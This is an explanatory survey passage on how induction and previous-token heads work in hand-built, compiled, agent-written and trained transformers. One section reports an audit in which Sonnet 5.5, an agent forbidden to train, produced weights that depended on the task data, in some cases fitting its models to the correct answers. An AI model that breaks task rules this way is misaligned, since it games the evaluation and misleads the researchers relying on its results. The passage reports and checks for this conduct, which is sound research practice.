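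The method compares internal vectors. If two models share an algorithm, a variant of the first model should be about as similar to the second as to the first. The score was high for models with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected that the sorting solutions are related. The same kind of test could be run on the previous-token pair and the pointer pair, whose members also produce the same answers in different ways.

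### Making compiled models less tidy

One objection to all these tests is that real weights are much messier. Lindner and colleagues tried to address it by compressing compiled models from their original width $D$ to a smaller width $d$. They trained a single $d \times D$ matrix $P$ and kept all other weights fixed. Each component writes $Px$ to the residual stream where it used to write $x$, and applies $P^T$ when it reads.

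Unlike a rotation, $P$ can't keep all the variables separate, so some have to overlap or disappear. $P$ is trained to keep the final output and each layer's output close to those of the original model. The compressed models dropped unneeded features and stored less important ones in superposition. This makes the residual stream more realistic, but the algorithm and the order of its steps still come from the program.

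*InterpBench* (2024) trains new weights for 85 models based on Tracr circuits and one based on a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2. Training swaps internal signals between two inputs and rewards each model for behaving as its circuit would under the same swap.

The copying program shows how such a swap works. Take the text S C A B D A, but replace `prev_tok` with its values from S B D A C A:

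| | Tokens | `prev_tok` | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First text | S C A B D A | – S C A B D | B |
| Second text | S B D A C A | – S B D A C | C |
| Swapped | S C A B D A | – S B D A C | D |

The program now finds A in `prev_tok` at D's position and returns D, which is not the answer to either text. A network passes if it also predicts D when a researcher swaps the signals of the component that should hold `prev_tok`. In a stricter test, the researcher swaps signals outside the circuit, which should leave the output unchanged. All *InterpBench* models passed both tests on every validation example.

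The *InterpBench* models have ordinary-looking weights, but their mechanisms are less certain than those of Tracr's models, because training checks a mechanism only on samples, while a compiler guarantees it for every input. The training objective also specified the mechanism. Weiss and colleagues had similarly trained a transformer to match a RASP program's attention patterns as well as its outputs. It reached 99.9% accuracy with attention much like the program's, but this doesn't tell us what the model would have learned from the outputs alone.

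### Ten parameters or sixty-two

AdderBoard is Papailiopoulos's contest to build the smallest model that can add ten-digit numbers. The records are 10 parameters for hand-coded models and 62 for trained ones. Ahmed (2026) mentions in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that coding agents helped build some of the entries.

These numbers depend heavily on the counting rules. Weights that a model reuses in several places count once, and fixed sine and cosine position encodings don't count at all. The 21-dimensional copying circuit shows how much such rules can matter:

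| What counts | Size of the copying circuit |
| --- | --- |
| Every entry of the embedding, position, QK, OV and unembedding matrices | 2,100 |
| Non-zero entries | 36 |
| Different non-zero values | 2 (1 and 10) |

Two numbers are not enough to describe this circuit, because most of its design lies in where the 1s go, which the last count does not include. A contest has to choose some rule for what counts as a parameter, but a model with 10 parameters can still contain a lot of structure that its code specifies and the count leaves out.

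The gap between 10 and 62 suggests that very small solutions exist that have not yet been found by training. It is less clear how much of the gap is due to training itself, because both records may still be beaten and the people who set them put in different amounts of effort. The contest is therefore better evidence of the minimum size of an adder than of the smallest size training can reach.

### Agents that write transformers

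In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), Mehta, Singh and colleagues gave both of the designer's jobs to AI agents. Each agent got a Python file with a small three-layer transformer and an empty function for setting its weights. The agent could change the architecture and hard-code any constants, but it couldn't train the model or compute answers outside the network. It had 30 to 50 rounds to revise the weights, and after each round it saw the model's accuracy on 200 examples.

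The 13 algorithmic tasks included adding and multiplying five-digit numbers, sorting digits, finding greatest common divisors and rewriting dates in a standard format. The four language tasks were classifying questions, judging the sentiment of a sentence, recognising paraphrases, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Three Claude models did each task twice. Mehta and colleagues then tested the results on hidden examples, 2,000 for each algorithmic task.

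| | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic runs with 100% hidden accuracy | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
| Median size of the smallest model with 100% visible accuracy | 166 parameters | 41,600 | 100,000 |
| Hidden accuracy on question classification | 87.3% | 86.6% | 71.1% |

The agents differed much more in the size of their models than in accuracy. Opus usually had an accurate model within the first tenth of its rounds and spent the rest shrinking it, from about 3,400 parameters to about 200 on average. On the language tasks, its models did better than always giving the most common answer, except on paraphrases, where they did worse. The best sentiment model has 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses positive words after a negation. This approach resembles MadHatter's grammar project, but an agent can write such rules much faster.

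None of the 17 tasks is the copying task, although some solutions reuse parts of the copying circuits. The model for evaluating expressions such as "1&0" has a previous-token head built from sines and cosines. Adjacent positions are 30 degrees apart, and the query is the current position's encoding rotated back one step and multiplied by 200. The target's neighbours score cos 30° = 0.866 of the maximum, or 26.8 less after scaling, so each gets about $e^{-27}$ as much attention as the target. The encoding repeats every 12 positions, which does no harm because the expressions have only ten tokens.

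The multiplication model turns the resting position into a calculator. In the copying circuit, the start token should take the attention only when nothing matches. Here, a position with a value of zero always takes nearly all of it. If $Z$ is the exponential of its score, another position $i$ with score $s_i$ gets

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{Z + \sum_k e^{s_k}} \approx \frac{e^{s_i}}{Z}$$

Raising one share no longer lowers the others, so the head can use the shares as ordinary multipliers. To multiply the first number by a digit $b$ of the second, it gives each digit of the first a score of $\log(bp)$, where $p$ is that digit's place value. The sum of the digits, each multiplied by its share, is then the product divided by $Z$, and the model scales it back up.

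Since $Z$ is around $10^{17}$, the model needs 64-bit numbers and fails with 32-bit ones. A parameter count doesn't reflect the extra precision, but Sanford and colleagues' measure of size would, because it multiplies heads, width and precision.

### Checking that the agents followed the rules

The software couldn't stop an agent from secretly training its model, so Mehta and colleagues checked for this afterwards. They altered the task data and reran the code that set the weights. If the weights changed, the agent had used the data to set them.

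| Saved versions | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights independent of the data | 1,303 | 1,042 | 1,311 |
| Weights depended on the data | 0 | 84 | 0 |
| Could not be checked | 31 | 215 | 27 |

In 50 of Sonnet's 84 cases, the weights depended on the correct answers. Mehta and colleagues excluded the run in which Sonnet had fitted its models to those answers. In a second audit, Opus read the code and logs to look for uninterpretable changes and other rule violations. This audit depends more on judgement, and other Opus sessions had written some of the models that Opus was judging.

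They also tested whether a short text could capture each of the best Opus models. One Opus session described the model in at most 200 words, and a new session rebuilt it from the description alone. All the rebuilt algorithmic models were 100% accurate on hidden examples. But Opus already knew how to solve these tasks, so the models it built without any description were also 100% accurate. The rebuilt models' accuracy is therefore no evidence that the descriptions were good.

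Model size is better evidence of how much of each design the descriptions contained. The rebuilt algorithmic models had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while those built without a description had 2,043 times as many. The language tasks allow a more direct comparison because the models make mistakes on them. The rebuilt models' errors had a correlation of 0.74 with the originals' errors, compared with 0.51 for models built without a description. The descriptions evidently contained a good part of each design. It's less clear how much a human reader would get from them, since the same AI model wrote and interpreted them.

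Unlike a proof, perfect scores on 2,000 examples don't show that a model is right on every input. The models also contain few new ideas. For edit distance, the agent gave each row of the textbook table its own layer, and for greatest common divisors it used Euclid's algorithm. Mehta and colleagues say that current agents combine known methods rather than invent new computational principles.

### Ordinary programs still score higher

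Mehta and colleagues' agents could test and revise the weights they wrote. A group at MIT had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write a network for the video game Breakout without doing so, in a single reply with no tools. The Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three runs, compared with the 517 that MIT had reported. These are small feed-forward networks without attention, so the experiment tests whether Astra can write weights in general, but not whether it can write those of a transformer.

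Astra wasn't reciting a network from memory. It wrote equally good networks for a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game that the researchers had made up, whereas its standard network scored almost nothing on either. MIT's comparison with a trained network, which scored only 25, is less impressive than it looks, because other researchers have reported about 679 for a well-tuned one. (The two scores may not be directly comparable.)

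The Turing researchers also asked each model for the same strategy as a Python program. The programs scored higher for every model:

| Model | Game | Python program | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Breakout | 580 | about 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Asterix | 301 | about 15 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Breakout | 439 | 19–68 |

Astra's networks scored between half and two thirds as high as its programs. The older models in the table could already work out how to play well but couldn't write that into weights, so the new skill is mainly translation into weights, which Tracr does mechanically. Most of these comparisons use very few runs, with only one for each program.

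Astra's Breakout network also looks like a compiled program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, and many of those have values in the hundreds, so its units act as switches. Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated the network back into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested. The translations also showed that the strategy is limited, because it moves the paddle to where the ball will land and ignores the bricks.

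Handwritten digits are harder because nobody has a short program for recognising them. Without access to any images, Astra wrote networks that were right 49.6% of the time on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%, and training a network of the same shape gives 96.7%. Mehta and colleagues also found that agents did better on algorithmic tasks than on language tasks. In both studies, agents wrote excellent weights when a known algorithm solved the task and much weaker ones when the solution had to come from data.

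AI models can also read weights, with mixed success. The MIT group reported that Astra found the heads that copy earlier text in small character-level models by multiplying the models' weight matrices, much as Elhage and colleagues do. Ahmed tested Opus 5.5 on image classifiers without letting it run code. It correctly identified that one network's outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals in a well-known dataset. After Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Opus still found the two groups but named the classes in their usual order, so every name was wrong.

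## Whether small trained models find the hand-built circuit

Elhage and colleagues found the previous-token pair in a trained model in 2021. They measured how much each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head in a small two-layer model without MLPs. One first-layer head was strongly linked to the keys of several second-layer heads. It attended mostly to the previous token, and a little to the current token and the one two back. Most other heads had no strong link between layers, so they could only add skip-trigrams, like the heads of a one-layer model.

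The second-layer heads behaved like induction heads on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where they helped predict the later pieces of names such as "Dursley". One famous paragraph is weak evidence, so the researchers also ran the model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token.

(For these plots, they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position. Otherwise, a resting position such as the start token would look important even though the head copies nothing from it.)

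They then checked the eigenvalues of the weights. In the hand-built circuit, the matching and copying paths are $I$ and $10\,I$, which have only positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the trained model, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues on both paths. The researchers had picked these heads for their large K-composition, but that did not guarantee positive eigenvalues, because K-composition measures only the size of a product of matrices, and a large product can have eigenvalues of either sign.

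However, the original composition diagram, which was later corrected, showed something narrower than composition, namely how far an induction head builds its queries from the subspace that the earlier head moved data into. This measure picks out the textbook link between a previous-token head and an induction head but filters out most others. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even the first trained example was larger than the minimal pair of heads.

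### How much of the loss the textbook rule recovers

An attention plot can't tell a researcher how much of a head's usefulness comes from the rule it seems to follow. Redwood Research measured this in the replication by Adam Scherlis that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. The Redwood researchers replaced one head's attention in a trained two-layer model with an ideal pattern, left the rest of the model alone, and compared three losses:

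$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{L_{\text{head removed}} - L_{\text{ideal attention}}}{L_{\text{head removed}} - L_{\text{trained}}}$$

For example, if the trained model has a loss of 3.50 and removing the head raises it to 3.70, an ideal pattern that brings the loss down to 3.57 recovers 0.13 of the 0.20 increase, or 65%.

For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to any token that followed an earlier copy of the current one recovered about 65%. Adding two-token matches, so that A B C … A B leads to C, recovered another 10 percentage points.

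The improved rule therefore fails to reproduce about a quarter of the induction head's contribution. The trained head could still be using the same mechanism, since the rule leaves out matches longer than two tokens and matches between similar tokens, and the head may also divide its attention better between several matches. The two main figures can't be combined into a score for the whole circuit, because each is a fraction of the effect of removing a different head. The test also replaces only the attention, leaving in place the trained OV matrices and everything else that the heads read and write.

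Redwood later tested the circuit with a harder method, causal scrubbing. The researchers specify which paths through the model matter, then run every other path on a different, randomly chosen text. If they are right about the paths, the loss should stay the same. They used a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, two of them induction heads, and looked only at tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when both induction heads received the other text. The scores below are shares of this 0.053 difference.

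The first hypothesis was the textbook circuit: the queries and values of the induction heads come only from the token embeddings, and the keys come only from a head that always copies the previous token. In the hand-built model this is exactly true, so scrubbing would change nothing. In the trained model it recovered 35%. The researchers then refined the hypothesis step by step:

| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
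| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Every first-layer head contributes, with attention that ignores the text at hand | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys may use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Three first-layer heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The previous-token head has a typical and an atypical mode | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

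The biggest failure was in the queries. Some first-layer heads attend mostly to the current token or to earlier occurrences of it, which has the same effect because the heads' values depend only on the token. Each of these heads adds a transformed copy of the token to the stream. By layer 2, the current token is represented by its embedding plus these copies, and the induction heads learned to read the sum. Removing the copies corrupts the query, even though the heads still compare the current token with a previous one. Much of the gap between 35% and 89% therefore comes from how the model represents a token rather than how it uses it.

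Other refinements do change the rule. The heads respond more strongly to longer matches, so the last three tokens matter. The previous-token head also doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into two meaningless tokens, and at "ve" the head skips them and attends to "I". A designer who writes a 1 below the diagonal of a position matrix wouldn't think of this exception, but it probably gives later heads more useful information.

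The last hypothesis in the table is also much less specific than the first, because it allows more paths and so rules out less. The researchers got 91% by letting four first-layer heads run unchanged in the queries and keys, which explains little about what those heads do.

### Why the circuit appears suddenly

In Olsson and colleagues' small models, induction heads formed between about 1 and 3 billion tokens into a training run of about 10 billion. The change was abrupt, even though training changes each weight only slightly at each step. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues looked for the cause by intervening during training in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024).

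The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Each input contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the pictures again, and the model had to give that picture's label. Because the labels changed at random from input to input, memorising them did not help. The model first learned to guess between the two labels in the input, stayed at 50% accuracy for a long time, and then quickly rose to 99.99%.

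A simple product shows how gradual learning can produce such a jump. Suppose the circuit has three parts with strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, all of which must be 1, and the loss is $\frac12(1 - abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1 - abc)\, bc$$

If all three strengths start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ start at 1 instead, it is 0.9. Each part learns slowly until the others work, so when all three start weak, the loss barely moves for a long time and then drops. If two parts are already in place, the third learns smoothly from the start. Singh and colleagues analysed a version of this model that uses vectors instead of single numbers.

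They then did the same with the real circuit. Using a technique they call clamping, they fixed some of its internal signals at ideal values throughout training and let the model learn the rest. To keep the comparison simple, they left only one second-layer head active.

| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | Loss during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
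| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar |
| All of layer 1's part | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Layer 1's part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Layer 1's part and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |
| Layer 1's part and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

The circuit therefore has three parts that depend on each other: recording the previous token, matching the query with that record, and copying the label to the output. The importance of copying is surprising, because earlier accounts treated it as the easy part and attributed the delay to the two attention heads needing each other. Researchers often use the previous-token head's attention as a sign of progress, but fixing it alone hardly helped. Supplying all of layer 1's part shortened the drop, which is consistent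 with the smeared-key models, where the built-in shift made the improvement happen earlier.

How quickly each part is learned also depends on a different property of the data. More kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the whole circuit. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they tested only this small task.

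Without clamping, training produced more than one copy of the circuit. All eight second-layer heads behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other barely changed it, yet the strongest head alone was enough for 98% accuracy. A researcher who removed heads one at a time could have concluded that most of them did nothing. Three first-layer heads recorded the previous token, with many-to-many connections to the induction heads. The model still learned the task when trained with any single second-layer head, but more slowly.

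### Three directions out of thousands

Gradient descent seems to build the induction head before the previous-token head. A designer would naturally do the reverse, because the induction head depends on the previous-token head. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) checked what an ordinary model learns, then worked out the order for a simplified one.

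The ordinary model had two layers with one head each, 32 tokens and 32 positions. Its task was again to find the label that followed an earlier item. Because a trained stream mixes its blocks, the researchers multiplied the learned matrices by the token and position embeddings to recover tables of tokens and positions. These tables look very much like the hand-built circuit. In layer 1, the large entries lie one step off the diagonal of the position table, where the matrix $L$ has its 1s. In layer 2, they lie on the diagonal of the block that compares the current token with the recorded one, and the output matrix reads the token that layer 2 copied. Some noise remains around these entries.

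The model adds position vectors to its residual stream, so it could have learned the pointer pair, but it learned the previous-token pair. This is also evidence about which pair a model learns when it could learn either, which results from GPT-2 and Olsson and colleagues' own models did not settle.

For their theoretical analysis, Muşat and colleagues changed the architecture so that each layer appends its output to the stream instead of adding it, which gives every role its own block. They also removed the value matrices and replaced the queries and keys with one matrix. Each text has $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then repeats one item. The items and labels are random vectors of length $D$. Each item carries a random tag, and its label carries the same tag with the two halves swapped, which links the two.

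The model has $28D^2$ parameters, or about 115,000 for $D = 64$. The researchers prove that training can change them in only 19 directions, whatever the size of the model. The proof rests on symmetry. If someone rotated all the item vectors in the same way, the data would look the same on average, so the average gradient must stay the same too. The only matrices that no rotation changes are multiples of the identity. Each block of the weights is therefore zero, a multiple of the identity or, for the tags, a mixture of the identity and the swap. This requires three assumptions:

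- All weights start at exactly zero.
- Every training step uses the average over all possible texts, not a sample.
- The data really do look the same after any rotation, which isn't true of natural language.

In experiments with ordinary random samples, the weights still ended up close to this form, and only three of the 19 numbers became large. These three form the induction circuit. One makes each label attend to its item, one makes the final item match that record, and one outputs the label found. When the researchers trained only these three, the model learned in almost the same way, but slightly faster.

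The other 16 numbers include those a pointer circuit would need to match items in layer 1 and to compare the copied tag with the labels' tags in layer 2. These were still small after training, and the untrained model's behavior suggests why. Before training, each head averages over everything it can attend to. The average at a label includes that label's own item, and gives it more weight than the averages at later labels do, because those cover more text. So a matching head in layer 2 already has a faint signal to use. The pointer circuit has no such signal in layer 2 to favor the right label, because the average at the final item contains all the tags equally.

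The same averages determine the order in which the model learns the parts of the circuit. As in Bietti and colleagues' model, it learns the output first, because even an average of everything in the text contains some of the right label. It then learns matching, using the faint record in layer 1. It learns sharp attention in layer 1 last, and does so quickly because the rest of the circuit can already use it.

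Muşat and colleagues prove this order and show that the total time grows in proportion to $N^2$, so twice as many pairs take about four times as long. Their proof also assumes that only the three numbers can change, that all input vectors are orthogonal, and that the final item always belongs to the last pair. They count a part as present once its number passes 0.5. This is an early stage, since a score of 0.5 gives the right position only about 8% of the attention among 20 positions.

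In the comments published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learn induction on artificial texts only four tokens long. He argued that what matters is how useful induction is on the data, not the length of the text itself. Later results support him, because the $N^2$ rule doesn't carry over to a different task.

### The same head in two circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer models with MLPs on first-order Markov chains with ten states. They drew $K$ chains at random before training and generated each training text from one of them. The model can predict well either by counting what followed the current state earlier in the text, as an induction head does, or by identifying which of the $K$ chains generated the text and using that chain's probabilities, which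 are stored in its weights.

The model learned both solutions, depending on the number of chains, $K$. At first, it used only the frequency of each state. It then memorised the chains if there were fewer than about 94, and otherwise abruptly learned the counting method, which also works on new chains. At intermediate values of $K$, it learned the counting method first and later switched to memorisation, so its performance on new chains got worse again.

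To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over many texts and measured how much the predictions changed. In the counting model, layer 1 attended to the previous state and layer 2 matched and copied, as in the hand-built circuit. But the signals that formed layer 2's queries, keys and values came mainly through the MLP between the two attention layers. This route leaves the rule unchanged but changes every matrix a researcher would read. Multiplying a QK matrix by an earlier head's OV matrix, as Elhage and colleagues do, would miss most of this path because the MLP isn't linear.

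The memorising model departs from the textbook more seriously. Its first layer also attends to the previous state, but its second layer doesn't match anything. It averages over the whole text:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a code $\lambda$. The second attention layer averages these codes into a vector $\varphi_n$ that identifies the chain. The second MLP, $\psi$, combines this vector with the current state $s_n$ to predict the next state.

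The code for a pair can't just be the sum of one vector for each state. The texts "abababab" and "aabbaabb" are both half a's and half b's, so averages of such sums would be almost the same for both, even though their patterns differ. This is why the circuit needs the first MLP. To test whether the average identifies the chain, the researchers took $\varphi_n$ from a text generated by one chain and inserted it while the model processed a text from another. The model then predicted using the first chain's probabilities.

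Both models have a previous-token head, so finding one doesn't prove that a model has an induction circuit. The attention in layer 2 distinguishes the two models. Good predictions on new data aren't proof either. Gibson and colleagues show in a simplified model that the averaging circuit, with suitable dimensions, can also handle chains that weren't in its training data.

Which circuit a model forms depends on which it learns faster. Near the threshold, models that differed only in their random starting weights either learned the induction circuit or never did, with few cases in between. When the researchers slowed learning in the induction circuit, the model needed more chains to form it. Giving the model each chain's identity had the same effect, because it sped up memorisation. A small early lead can therefore decide which circuit forms, even if the other would have predicted better in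 the end.

They also explain why the induction circuit forms at all. In a simplified model without MLPs, the circuit depends on the strength $\delta$ of attention to the previous state in layer 1 and the strength $\beta$ of matching in layer 2. A careful calculation shows that training pushes each slightly in the right direction, although a rougher one suggests that neither helps without the other, so training could get stuck or push both the wrong way. In texts of length $N$, the push on $\beta$ is roughly proportional to $\log N/N$ and the push on $\delta$ to $1/N$. Matching therefore grows faster at first, as in Muşat and colleagues' model.

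The push on $\delta$ arises because a chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. The researchers tested this by replacing the second-to-last state in each text with a random draw. As predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time, because its growth depended entirely on $\beta$.

If the model learns only from the last prediction in each text, the theory gives a formation time proportional to $N/\log N$. Going from 512 to 1,024 states then makes training about 1.8 times as long, rather than the four times given by the $N^2$ rule. The difference probably comes from the tasks. In a long chain with ten states, the current state has occurred many times, and every occurrence gives evidence, whereas each item in the other task has only one earlier copy. Neither rule necessarily holds for language models. Gibson and colleagues note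 that their formula holds for plain gradient descent and a simple position scheme, and that other optimisers and position encodings introduce effects it doesn't cover.

### Training for readable weights

Ordinary training optimizes only the model's predictions, so it doesn't favor weights as compact as those of AdderBoard's hand-coded adders, or one rotation of the residual stream over another. One remedy is to force most weights to zero during training. Few rotations preserve those zeros, so the individual dimensions are more likely to be interpretable.

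Gao and colleagues did this in 2025 with a transformer trained on Python code. About 99% of its weights are zero, and they reported that the rest form small, readable circuits. The QK and OV matrices of the hand-built copying circuit are about equally sparse, and each of their non-zero entries has an obvious purpose. To find out how often trained weights also have an obvious purpose, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested weights one at a time, without first choosing a behaviour to explain.

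Researchers set a single weight to zero and recorded where in a large text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read the text at these places and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to pick out the positions where the weight matters. One weight in a code model might matter only at numbers such as "200" and "201". In a model trained on children's stories, one weight mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted".

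To test a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except at the positions that the function picks out. If the description is right, this should recover nearly all the performance lost by removing the weight everywhere. They also removed the weight only at those positions, which should recover almost none of it. A description passes if the first run recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, the second recovers at most 25%, and the function picks out no more than half of the text. For the strictest measure, the description also had to hold up reliably on ten pieces of text not used to write it.

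| Model | Passes on the text used to write the description | Passes reliably on new text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the non-zero weights. The two story models have the same architecture, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is the best evidence that sparsity itself makes weights more readable. The comparison with the code model is less clean, because code may be easier to describe than stories. Among the weights with the largest effect on the loss, about a quarter passed in the sparse models. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, which is higher than the strict results for the two sparse models.)

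Even so, roughly 85 to 90% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models failed. Some of them may do several jobs that a short description can't cover, and others have so little effect that the test can't measure it reliably. Even a weight that passes is less fully explained than a hand-written one, because the description gives only where the weight matters, not what it contributes there or which other weights it works with. The test covered only MLP weights, so it can't show whether sparse training would produce a readable induction head.

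Sparsity makes a model worse at prediction. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that Gao and colleagues' model keeps only some of its ability to model language. The sparse story model that Drori trained in 2026 recovers part of the lost performance by keeping its output layer dense.

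## How heads in large language models differ from the hand-built circuit

Heads that pass the behavioural test for induction are easy to find in language models. In the eight small open models that *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) covers, the best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on prefix matching, while a random head would score about 0.01. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains such heads with the two-layer pair and adds only that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs. Other work adds some detail about how each part of the circuit works, from finding the previous token and passing on the record to matching and copying.

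### Finding the previous token in GPT-2

The hand-built previous-token head uses a matrix that pairs each position vector with the one before it. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, so it could do the same. But its main previous-token heads don't need a distinct vector for each position. If every ten neighbouring positions share one averaged vector, the attention of these heads hardly changes. The model can still repeat "apple orange" in the right order with over 99% confidence, and it starts to fail only when 50 to 100 positions share a vector.

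The exact order comes from the causal mask. Early heads that spread their attention evenly over all visible tokens add some position information to the residual stream, much like the head that outputs $1/t$ in the construction without position encoding. Stopping every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3 disrupts head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, both counted from 0), even when the position vectors are intact. The position information in later layers also differs from the original vectors, so multiplying a later head's QK matrix by the table of position vectors would be misleading here, although it works for small models.

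Heads 2.2 and 3.3 attend mostly to the previous token because their scores rise with position, which favours recent tokens, and fall for tokens that match the current one, which rules out the current token itself. This leaves the previous token with the highest score. Both heads give it about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined. A score that rises by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ per position would produce this ratio, because each further step back would get a third as much attention.

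Unlike the hand-built head, this method can fail when a token immediately repeats. If the score rises by 1.1 per position and drops by 5 for a matching token, the last A in S C A B D A puts 71% of its attention on the previous token, D, as it should. In S C A A, the previous token is also an A and receives the penalty, so the last A puts 71% of its attention on C and only 1% on the previous token.

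Head 4.11 is much sharper and gives the previous position about a hundred times as much attention as the next-highest position. It combines the signals of six rougher heads in layers 1 to 3. Blurring the position information just before head 2.2 badly damages that head, but blurring it just before 4.11 has little effect because the earlier heads have already used it. Like those earlier heads, 4.11 has trouble with doubled tokens.

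Head 4.11 also supplies the record that induction heads use. In a prompt that asks GPT-2 to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", the model gives "turtle" a probability of 99% after "ninja". When 4.11 is redirected to record "ninja" at "pirate" and its output is doubled, the probability of "pirate" rises to 65% and that of "turtle" falls to 26%, as K-composition predicts. Having to double the output suggests that other heads carry part of the record, although one prompt isn't enough to establish how much.

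### Narrow channels and wide ones

In the hand-built circuit, the record travels in a block that nothing else uses. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for something similar in GPT-2 small. They calculated Elhage and colleagues' composition measure for pairs of heads that earlier research had shown to work together. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones.

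They then split each head's matrix into independent pieces with a singular value decomposition:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

Each piece reads from one direction of the stream and writes to one direction, with strength $s_i$. If a head sends information through one piece, the measure for that piece can be high even when the other 63 mask it in the total.

Most of the examples come from sentences like "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". One head detects that "John" has occurred twice. Several inhibition heads send this information to a mover head, which copies the other name. One piece of inhibition head 8.6 had a composition score with the mover head five standard deviations above the average piece's. The head that detects the repetition used two pieces. Removing the highest-scoring piece of an inhibition head generally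 reduced the mover head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%.

These channels carry position information. Changing the strength of a single direction shifts the mover head's attention away from either the first name or the second, whatever the names are. The inhibition heads work through Q-composition, so this link resembles the pointer circuit more than the previous-token pair.

Merullo and colleagues tested previous-token head 4.11 with induction head 5.5 and found no piece that stood out. This doesn't rule out a reserved block, because their method finds narrow channels and can't distinguish a wide block from a diffuse mixture. In the 21-dimensional copying circuit, the first head's OV matrix has five equal pieces, and each scores 0.45 with the induction head. Identifying one of 50,257 tokens requires many directions, whereas recording "first or second name" requires only one.

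The narrow channels also become crowded as the number of items grows, whereas a one-hot block does not. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 a list of objects, then the same list with one missing, and asked for the missing one. Three inhibition components span a space in which different regions make the mover head attend to different places in the list. With nine or ten objects, these regions become small and fragmented. Moving the internal vector into the right region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four.

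Rotary models are harder to analyse with this method, because they have no single QK matrix to multiply by an earlier head's pieces.

### Copying words instead of tokens

A tokenizer may split "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". The hand-built circuit would copy these tokens one at a time, as some heads in language models do. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second group of heads, which they call concept induction heads, that copy whole words.

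To find heads that carry more than the next token, researchers built prompts in which a random sequence followed by a multi-token word appears twice. They took a head's output at the token just before the second copy of the word, inserted it into a prompt with no first copy, and checked whether the word's *second* token became more likely at the next position. A head that carries only the next token shouldn't raise this probability much. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens instead and checked the first token.

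In this test on Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, the two groups of heads hardly overlapped. Token heads attend to the next token, as in the hand-built circuit. Concept heads tend to attend to the last token of the next word, so at a second "the", after an earlier "the windowpane", they attend to "ane". A previous-token head would have recorded "the" at "window", two tokens before "ane". This one-step record isn't enough for a concept head, so some other part of the model presumably carries the information further.

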